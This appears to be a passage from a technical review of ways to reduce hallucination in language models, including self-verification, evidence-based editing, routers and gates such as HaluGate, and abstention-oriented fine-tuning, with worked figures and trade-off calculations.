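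Tie and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification on models newer than Llama 65B, with about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over several models, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 2.3 points on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), and lowered it by 1.4 points on common-sense questions. The largest gain, from 18.6% to 37.4%, was on the graduate-level science test GPQA. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so something other than lack of knowledge must have made many of the first answers wrong.

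With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the procedure had a repair rate of 40.8% and a harm rate of 7.5% on three difficult datasets. At those rates, it would lower accuracy if more than about 84% of the first answers were already right. Tie and colleagues list one model call per problem, which suggests that they used a joint version, in which the model can see the draft while checking it. The factored version might do better.

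They found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and suggest that it already does much of the checking while writing its first answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Its explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix. If so, better models have fewer errors to repair, repair a smaller share of them, and have more right answers that revision could make wrong.

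There is evidence that models can detect mistakes without help. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models recovered within the same response, sometimes by pointing out the error. However, the models might never have made these errors themselves. Recovering from a slip is easier than correcting an error that comes from false information the model has learned, and the objection about shared knowledge concerns errors of this second kind.

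### What evidence changes

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a study of speech recognition, allows a fairly direct comparison between checking with and without evidence. Models corrected draft transcripts either from the text alone or with the original audio. When they corrected their own drafts on three collections of recordings, the text-only version introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, compared with 1.0% to 2.6% for the version with audio. In one case, the text-only model changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

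The audio helped the models in some ways, but with it they repaired slightly fewer errors in their own drafts because they changed less overall. When they corrected another system's drafts, they repaired more, though differences in the prompts may explain part of that.

For written answers, the evidence is usually documents. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that writes questions about a draft, searches the web for each one, and asks a model whether the draft and the best passage imply the same answer. It edits the draft only if the answers differ, and it rejects very large edits. Gao and colleagues compared it with EFEC, an editor that Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, fine-tuned to correct factual errors using evidence. They gave both editors the same drafts and evidence.

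Human raters judged how many sentences the evidence supported (attribution) and whether the new text fully kept the intent of the old one. Each row covers 150 drafts:

| Drafts | Supported before | Supported after EFEC | Supported after RARR | Intent kept by EFEC | Intent kept by RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 48.3% | 43.4% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 51.7% | 31.5% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
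| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 48.7% | 28.3% | 39.7% | 95.6% |

EFEC gained more attribution every time, largely by discarding text. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and dated the commission's start to 2014 and its report to 2016. EFEC kept only the 2014 start, which is fully supported. RARR corrected 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else.

EFEC's training explains much of this. Gao and colleagues point out that EFEC learned from single sentences, so it tends to compress a passage into one sentence. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) adds that EFEC's original task required an edit even when the claim already matched the evidence. RARR left unchanged 90% of the well-supported answers to factual questions.

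Because RARR edits cautiously, more than half of the sentences still lacked support after its edits. It tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including some that it should delete. Its edits can also introduce errors. In one case it changed a television series' network from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV after finding a page about reruns. In another it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

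Outdated evidence can cause errors too. If the search for the port's director returned the 2023 report, an evidence-based editor could change a correct "Lind" to "Ortiz" and raise the attribution score.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways to repair an unsupported claim. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A fine-tuned detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers, of which 740 had marked passages and 176 had none. It missed another 203 answers that had them, so the system never repaired those.

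The system split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A checking model (Qwen-2.5-32B) estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims scored below 0.5. Each method then treated these claims differently:

- Deletion removed them all.
- Extraction replaced a claim with the most similar passage from the source, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check.
- Rewriting had a smaller model reword the claim. If the result failed a check, the system tried extraction and then deletion.

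The check looked for numbers, dates and names missing from the source, and tested whether the source supported the new text. In one case, the source said only that a woman could go to prison for 15 years, but the answer added that she was arrested on March 26. Deletion removed the whole sentence, while the other two methods kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three judge models from different families then decided whether each complete answer contained unsupported content:

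| | Untouched | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Rewriting reduced judged hallucination by 28.4, 20.9 or 1.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, although the difference between extraction and rewriting was not statistically significant with the Llama judge. Deletion left the least hallucination and the least text, but this does not make it the best method, because a system that deleted every answer would score 0% hallucination.

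Keeping more text isn't necessarily better either. In one answer, extraction replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its cluttered menu, and the measure counted the new sentence as kept text. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask readers which versions they found more useful, so the results aren't enough to decide which method to use.

### How far to trust the judges

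The judges agreed poorly with each other and with the human annotations. Of the 176 answers that people had marked clean, Qwen classified only 25.6% as clean before any repair, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The Qwen judge was the same model as the checker, so it might favour repairs the checker had approved.

The human annotations show the effect of deletion more clearly, although Mulakkayala and colleagues could match only 6,921 of the claims to them. The last column shows what deleting the same number of claims at random would do.

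| | Before | After deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims left | 6,921 | 4,337 | 4,337 |
| Claims that people marked unsupported | 1,206 | 171 | 756 |
| Other claims | 5,715 | 4,166 | 3,581 |
| Share unsupported | 17.4% | 3.9% | 17.4% |

By this measure, deletion was very effective at removing unsupported claims, but it also removed 27% of the other claims. The remaining 171 unsupported claims could affect at most 19% of the 916 answers, yet the judges still flagged 54% to 95% of the answers. Unmatched claims and errors that the annotators missed may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to the judges flagging too much.

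The checker was also too strict. It marked 2,584 claims as unsupported, but people had marked only 1,035 of them, so the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have spared 451 of the 1,549 wrongly marked claims and let through 83 more unsupported ones. The stricter setting is therefore worthwhile only if letting through an unsupported claim does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as losing a good one.

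## Routing requests and combining checks

Most of the checks described so far need extra model calls, and several damage right answers, so a wrapper works better if it uses them only where they are likely to help. A router can decide whether to check a draft, search for documents, or pass the request to a stronger model. In the port question, a search or a stronger model might supply Lind's name, while a check can only approve or reject the draft.

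### How a router is built

Most routers are small classifiers. Building one takes five steps:

1. Label a set of requests with the path that each should take.
2. Choose the features the router reads. These are usually the text of the request, and sometimes a draft answer or its token probabilities.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
4. Set a threshold on the classifier's score.
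5. Connect each outcome to a path, such as answering directly or searching first.

The labels determine what the router learns, and they differ a lot between systems:

| Decision | Example | What the label records | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the answer? | HaluGate | Whether the prompt asks for facts | Check, or pass through |
| Search? | Adaptive-RAG | How complex the question is | No search, one search, several searches |
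| Use a stronger model? | RouteLLM | Which model's answer was preferred | Weaker model, stronger model |

A label can be right for one model and wrong for another, since a large model may be able to answer a question that a small one has to look up. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) raises this objection to Adaptive-RAG, whose classifier may not match what a given model can do. Developers should therefore retest the router when they upgrade the model. A label must also suit the stage at which the router acts. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) points out that a label meaning "this answer is good enough, stop searching" cannot train a router that acts before there is an answer.

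*Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a tutorial based on work in financial services, recommends setting the threshold using 500 to 1,000 questions with expert answers. The developer tries each value from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one with the best F1. The resulting thresholds were 0.75 for general policy questions, 0.80 for product questions and 0.85 for regulatory questions. Below the threshold, the system refers the customer to a person.

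Being stricter when the stakes are higher is consistent with the break-even rule. But the score here is the similarity between the question and the retrieved documents, so a cut-off of 0.85 doesn't mean 85% of the answers are right. F1 also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer does. The procedure is worth copying if the developer replaces F1 with the expected score, but the three numbers would not be valid for another search system.

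### HaluGate, a router with a checker behind it

HaluGate is part of a router from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models. vLLM's December 2025 blog post *Token-Level Truth* explains it with a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a lookup tool, which correctly returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles this in three stages.

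The **prompt classifier** is a small model that detects whether a prompt asks for facts. The vLLM team trained it on 50,000 examples from 14 datasets, using trivia and reading-comprehension questions as examples that need a check, and story prompts, code and requests for opinions as examples that don't. The default threshold is 0.6. The team reports a validation accuracy of 96.4% and a running time of about 12 milliseconds.

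**Token-level detection.** If the prompt asks for facts and a tool has returned output, another small model reads that output, the question and the answer. It marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans. Here it would flag "1950" and "500 meters".

**Entailment check.** Another model compares each flagged span with the tool's output and labels the span as supported, contradicted, or neither. If the span is supported, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.

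The classifier's 96.4% accuracy is less informative than it sounds. The classifier labels the type of request rather than the chance of an error, so "Debug this Python code" counts as needing no check, although a model can easily invent a function that does not exist. The datasets also differ in style, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of a trivia question. Real users often mix a factual question with another request. The accuracy is also an average over both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how many factual prompts the classifier misses.

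The detector is much weaker. vLLM reports an F1 of 59%, with nearly half of hallucinations missed and a third of flags false. vLLM argues that adding the entailment check makes the system useful, because the detector provides recall and the check provides precision. The check could plausibly improve precision, but the detector's recall is poor and the check cannot raise it, because it runs only on spans the detector has already flagged. It may even lower recall by discarding some correct flags.

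HaluGate also checks only faithfulness, so with the 2023 report it would pass "Ortiz" and flag "Lind". When a factual prompt comes with no tool output or documents, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and can only mark it as unverified.

HaluGate is a gate only when a developer configures it to block the answers it flags. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, the project's documentation, detection is off by default, and a developer who turns it on chooses one of four actions: block the answer, add a warning to its text, add a warning to the response's headers, or only record the result. The sample configuration uses headers, which carry technical information that users see only if the application displays it.

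Which requests get checked also depends on how the triggering rule combines signals. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes rules that use AND, OR and NOT. The blog post's example checks a request if it is factual AND belongs to the "general" subject area, while the documentation's example uses OR. A factual question about medicine would trigger the OR rule but not the AND rule.

### Missed detections multiply

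A checker behind a router can only catch errors in the requests that reach it. Suppose a router flags 90% of the requests that would get a wrong answer, and the checker catches 70% of the wrong answers it sees. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of wrong answers. Of the 37 in every 100 that get through, 27 pass the checker and 10 never reach it, so even a perfect checker would miss those 10.

The 63% assumes that the checker would have done equally well on the errors the router missed. If the checker would have missed all of those errors too, the pair would catch 70%, the same as the checker alone. If it would have caught all of them, the pair would catch only 60%. A developer can find out which case is closer by running the checker on a random sample of the requests that the router lets pass.

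For HaluGate, suppose the classifier flags 96.4% of factual prompts and the detector catches 53% of the errors. The 53% is roughly what vLLM's description implies, although a share of spans or tokens is not the same as a share of answers. Together, the two would catch about 51% of errors. If only half of the factual requests came with tool output, that would fall to about 26%. A better prompt classifier could hardly improve this, because most of the missed errors are lost after the classification step.

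The router avoids unnecessary checks, but vLLM's estimates of the savings conflict. According to the blog post, about 35% of requests are non-factual, and skipping them gives a 72.2% efficiency gain. The later paper puts the non-factual share at 40–60% and the savings in proportion to it, which is much more plausible.

### Deciding whether to search

Two older systems introduced the main ways of deciding when to search. In Adaptive-RAG (2024), a classifier built on a small language model predicts, before the main model writes anything, whether the question needs no search, one search or several.

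FLARE, from 2023, decides whether to search as the model writes. If a token's probability falls below a threshold, FLARE runs a search and the model rewrites that part using the results. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), FLARE forms the query by removing the uncertain tokens from the sentence. If the model wrote "The port's director is Ortiz" with a low probability for the name, FLARE would search for "The port's director is", so a wrong name could not affect the search. If the name's probability were high, FLARE would not search. FLARE also needs token probabilities, so it cannot work with GPT-6 Astra.

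*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Twenty-seven of the methods were uncertainty scores like those a gate uses, but here they triggered a search instead of an abstention. The table shows the share of responses that contained the right answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The method in the last row measures how similar the sampled answers are in wording.

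| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% (0) | 44.6% (0) | 28.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 61.0% (1) | 49.6% (1) | 41.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 62.8% (0.54) | 49.6% (0.98) | 41.4% (2.34) | 45.4% (2.64) |
| FLARE | 64.8% (1.39) | 45.0% (2.07) | 37.2% (4.07) | 42.4% (2.85) |
| Agreement among samples | 64.6% (0.22) | 51.2% (0.58) | 41.0% (0.95) | 37.6% (0.97) |

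On TriviaQA, searching every time did slightly worse than never searching, because irrelevant documents can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. Using simple agreement among samples to decide when to search did at least as well as always searching on all four datasets, and it needed far fewer searches on the first two. The differences are small, though. On Natural Questions, the gap between 51.2% and 49.6% is eight questions out of 500.

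HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain questions that combine several facts. Uncertainty scores matched the more complex systems on HotpotQA, but trailed Adaptive-RAG by nearly 8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty scores match those systems on such questions therefore holds for the first dataset but not the second. Adaptive-RAG could search again after reading the first results, while the uncertainty methods searched at most once. When a question needs a chain of facts, the number of searches allowed matters more than how well the system decides whether to search at all.

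They also describe the uncertainty scores as much cheaper, but their table seems to count all the samples for one question as a single model call. On Natural Questions, it lists 1.6 calls per question for the agreement method, which is one call plus 0.58 searches. A developer who pays for each sample would save much less.

#### Searching too much

A search can also make a model answer when it should abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about future events, contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

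On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (a reported relative increase of 24.0%) and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% (a reported relative decrease of 12.8%). Much of the fall in correct abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. For most of the models, then, search improved accuracy far more than it reduced correct abstention.

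More searches bring diminishing returns. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes one study in which accuracy levelled off after about three searches. In another study it describes, forcing extra searches raised the cost without improving accuracy, and small models often repeated nearly the same query. A fixed search limit is a sensible default, although the right limit depends on the model and the questions.

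Training a model to decide when to search has not eliminated unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) used reinforcement learning to discourage them, but the resulting models still searched on 60.6% of the questions they could answer from memory.

### Deciding whether to use a stronger model

Two early systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, route requests at different points. FrugalGPT is a cascade that sends each request to a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer scores badly. RouteLLM chooses between a weaker and a stronger model before either has answered. A cascade has more information to base its choice on because it has a draft answer, but the drafts it discards still cost money. It also has the usual weakness of a gate, since a confident wrong answer from the cheap model scores well and the request never reaches the more expensive one.

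In both cases, the developer trades accuracy against price. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit with more than 16 routers, scores each router by α × performance − β × cost, where the developer chooses the weights α and β.

Recent evaluations of routers have been discouraging. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routers on ten datasets with 13 models, ranging from GPT-5 to much cheaper ones. They compared each router with the simplest alternative, sending every request to the best single model, GPT-5.

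- The best router's accuracy was about 4% higher than GPT-5's, in relative terms.
- At GPT-5's accuracy, the largest saving was 31.7% of the cost.
- FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, another early router, struggled to save money without losing accuracy.
- OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. It chooses from its own set of models, which users could not change, so this comparison is rough.

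In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that picks the best model for each dataset, so they had probably learned to tell mathematics from code rather than to judge individual questions. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the leading routers were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. A guess is most likely to be false on such questions, so these routers would be least useful where hallucination is the main concern. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts a refusal and a false answer alike, so their results don't show whether routing reduced hallucination.

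Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) describe a related problem in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, where several routers tested on a benchmark with 11 models sent almost every question to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. A perfect router, given the results in advance, would have chosen the cheapest of the equally good models and used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split a router's score for each model into two parts:

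score of model i on question x = average score of model i + adjustment for question x

They then looked at questions that an expensive and a cheaper model had answered equally well. A router based on regression preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of these cases. With only the models' average scores, the figure was 98.6%. With only the adjustments for individual questions, the three types of router they examined this way preferred the expensive model 46.0% to 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The preference therefore came from each model's average score, and the router's choice of GPT-4 was little evidence that the question was hard. Their own router, EquiRouter, learns to choose the cheaper model when two would do equally well.

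A router could also choose models by how often they hallucinate. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes how the vLLM project feeds HaluGate's results for each model back into its routing rules. This could work even if the detector misses half of all errors, as long as it misses about the same share for every model. If one model's errors are harder to detect, the router will wrongly favour it.

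### Blocking when either of two checks fires

A wrapper can run two checks on every answer, instead of placing one behind the other, and block any answer that fails either check. This catches more errors but also blocks more right answers.

In the earlier example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a gate blocks 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If a second gate has the same rates and errs independently of the first, a wrong answer passes both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together the gates block 91% of wrong answers. A right answer passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they also block 19% of right answers.

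The combined catch rate falls if the gates tend to miss the same wrong answers. Suppose the first gate catches 70% of wrong answers and the second catches only 30% of those the first missed. Together they catch 70% + 30% × 0.3 = 79%. In the worst case, the second gate catches none of them and the total stays at 70%. The table assumes throughout that false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Wrong answers given | Right answers given | Selective risk |
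|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Either gate blocks, independent misses | 27 | 567 | 4.5% |
| Either gate blocks, partly shared misses | 63 | 567 | 10.0% |
| Either gate blocks, identical misses | 90 | 567 | 13.7% |
| Both gates must object, independent misses | 153 | 693 | 18.1% |

If both gates miss the same errors, adding the second makes things worse, because it stops no further errors and removes 63 right answers. If their misses are independent, the second gate stops 63 wrong answers and removes 63 right ones, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the credit for a right one. If their misses partly overlap, it stops only 27 wrong answers while still removing 63 right ones, so the penalty has to be more than about 2.3 times the credit.

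Rejecting an answer only when both gates flag it protects right answers but lets more wrong ones through. HaluGate's entailment check works this way, since a span stays flagged only if both models flag it.

Most pairs of checks probably miss some of the same errors, because repeated samples, rewordings and even different models often share errors. A check against a document is more likely to err independently of a score based on sampling. A developer can measure the overlap by running both checks on labelled answers and counting how many of the errors missed by the first check the second one catches.

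### Testing the case for combining an instruction with a gate

Hintsanen's experiment directly tests this either-or rule. The gate blocks an answer if the support deficit, S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3, is above 0.55. The combined version withholds an answer if the gate blocks it or if the model itself declines, following an instruction in its prompt. Hintsanen concludes that reducing hallucination to near zero required both mechanisms.

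The 50 items came in five groups of ten: questions that the supplied text answers, questions it does not answer, questions with two contradictory sources, questions with related text that lacks the answer, and unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply. The right response to the last four groups was to abstain. The table gives accuracy, which includes correct abstentions, followed by the share of items with a hallucination. The figures in the last row were calculated rather than measured.

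| Version | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 50% / 50% | 62% / 38% | 70% / 30% |
| Instruction only | 94% / 6% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Gate only | 76% / 24% | 80% / 20% | 82% / 18% |
| Instruction and gate | 96% / 4% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Always abstain | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% |

Since 40 of the 50 items call for abstention, a program that declines every item scores 80%. The gate alone does no better on GPT-4o-mini, does worse on GPT-3.5-turbo, and beats that score by one item on GPT-4o.

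This comparison slightly understates how well the gate performed. With the gate, every model answered all ten answerable questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini's hallucinated answers fell from 19 to 10. But if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, GPT-4o-mini's 10 right and 10 wrong answers total zero, the same as declining every question. The instruction alone gave nine right answers and no wrong ones.

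On both GPT-4o models, most of the gate's failures were the seven mentioned earlier, which involved contradictory sources. On GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone prevented all ten errors of this kind.

The results therefore don't support the claim that both mechanisms were necessary. On the two GPT-4o models, the instruction alone brought hallucination to zero, and adding the gate changed none of the overall figures. On the third model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate reduced hallucinations from three to two. Hintsanen states in advance that a larger replication would count against the gate if the combined version hallucinated no less than the instruction alone. This small experiment already produced that result on both GPT-4o models.

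With ten items per group, the percentages for each group are also very uncertain. Seven failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The gate had no false abstentions on ten answerable questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The instruction's "10% over-cautious abstention" is a single question, so there is no good evidence that the gate is less likely than the instruction to withhold right answers.

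#### The test without any source text

Hintsanen also ran 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, whether or not it was true. The shares of questions on which each version abstained were:

| Version | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Gate only | 100% | 98% | 99% |
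| Instruction and gate | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Hintsanen interprets this as evidence that the gate provides a minimum level of abstention regardless of the model's ability. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the gate is close to a rule against answering without documents. Without source text, C is zero, so an answer passes only if A + P is at least 1.35. If only two of the three samples agree, A is 0.67 and the rewording has to produce an answer with an overlap of at least 0.68. If all three disagree, the answer cannot pass.

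A developer may want that, and the gate did enforce it on GPT-3.5-turbo, which ignored the instruction 38% of the time. But a one-line program that blocks every request without source text would score 100% and avoid the roughly 22 model calls per question that Hintsanen estimates for the full system. Any refusal counts as a success on this test, so it cannot show whether the gate separates true answers from false ones.

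Under the either-or rule, the combined version should abstain whenever the instructed model does, but on GPT-4o-mini the instruction alone produced 100 abstentions and the combined version produced 98. The likely reason is random sampling, since the model can decline a question in one run and answer it in another. The gate's one-item benefit on GPT-3.5-turbo in the main experiment could easily have the same cause.

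Hintsanen proposes adding a check for contradictions between the sources before the model answers. This is more promising than the gate itself, because it could reveal a conflict even if the model always follows the same source. It would still not catch "Ortiz", because the port question has only one source.

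## What fine-tuning changes that a wrapper cannot

A wrapper has to work with the model's existing tendency to guess. Fine-tuning can change that tendency, so that the model declines doubtful questions in a single call, without a gate. Developers can teach this with examples of refusal or with rewards.

### Training on examples of refusal

To build the examples, a developer asks the model questions with known answers and notes which ones it gets wrong. The developer then trains it to reply "I don't know" to those questions and to answer the others. *TIAR* (2026) describes a variant that supplies several answers to each question and uses preference training to teach the model when to pick "I don't know".

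A model trained to refuse may refuse too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to abstain, using 1,000 questions and retrieved documents. These are the results for two of them, Trust-Align 3B and Trust-Align 7B:

| | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

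After training, the 3B model declined 395 answerable questions. The original model had answered 43% of those correctly, compared with 49% of all answerable questions, so declining questions at random would have worked almost as well. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off. A developer could get much the same effect by making a gate stricter.

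### Rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and software scores them. To teach abstention, the score needs three levels:

- R = +1 if the answer is right
- R = 0 if the model says "I don't know"
- R = −λ if the answer is wrong

This is the scoring behind the break-even rule, now applied during training. With λ = 0, it becomes the usual reward for reasoning models, under which a guess can never lose points. A common form of the training takes four steps:

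1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. Software scores each answer.
3. It subtracts the average score of the group from each score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose the eight answers to a hard question are two right, four wrong and two "I don't know". With λ = 1, the average score is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the average, so it becomes more likely. With λ = 0, the average is +0.25, and wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0, so training discourages them equally. On an easier question with five right, one wrong and two "I don't know", the average with λ = 1 is +0.5, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. In general, this reward encourages abstention on a question only when the model's accuracy on its attempts is below λ/(1 + λ).

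If all eight answers are "I don't know", every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *KARL* (2026) shows that a fixed reward can push a model into abstaining too much early in training, and the model may never recover. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, instead sets a separate reward for each question. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a penalty that changes during training to prevent excessive abstention. When p = 0.8, the reward for abstaining is therefore at most 0.2.

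### Penalties in the prompt and penalties in training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested both places where a developer can put the penalty. They first described this scoring in a prompt to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Different versions of the prompt stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and one version stated no penalty.

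On school mathematics (GSM8K), the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA), none abstained, although they got 6% to 36% wrong. In one mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number anyway.

On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override training is therefore too strong, as the earlier experiments with stated thresholds also suggest.

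They then put the penalty into the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, and trained a separate copy of a small model for each value of λ. The first task was logic puzzles in which each of five to seven people either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0, Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong. It mostly declined the hard puzzles. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

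These puzzles are a poor model of factual hallucination. Before training, about 90% of the model's attempts at hard puzzles ran past the length limit, and the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it could not finish in time. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% mentioned time or effort. The model probably learned partly when to stop working, which is useful but different from recognising a false belief.

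The second task used 2,538 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| λ in training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9 points, although 1.4 points of the improvement came from fewer badly formatted answers, which count as wrong. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but also reduced right answers by 19 points, so the increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

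The third task, medical exam questions from a set called MedMCQA, depends more on recalled facts. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only half of them with λ = 0:

| λ in training | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% |

With λ = 10, the model declined 99.6% of the questions. That is sensible for a model that is rarely more than 91% likely to be right, but such a model would be useless as a medical assistant. The tendency to decline carried over to a new format, MedQA, whose questions are about ten times as long. There, the λ = 2 model answered 26% of the questions and got 73% of those right.

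These experiments do not directly measure how much better training is than a prompt, because the prompted and trained models were different. The closest test comes from another model, which Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MATH with a different penalty in each prompt. Even after this training, the stated penalty had only a weak effect on how often the model abstained. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points across the range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

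### Training compared with a confidence gate

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested a method closer to a gate. They trained a copy of the same model to state a calibrated confidence with each MATH answer, then released only the answers whose confidence was above the break-even threshold. The last column gives the score difference in points per 100 questions.

| λ | Gate: right / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: right / wrong | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation |
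|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | 18.6 |

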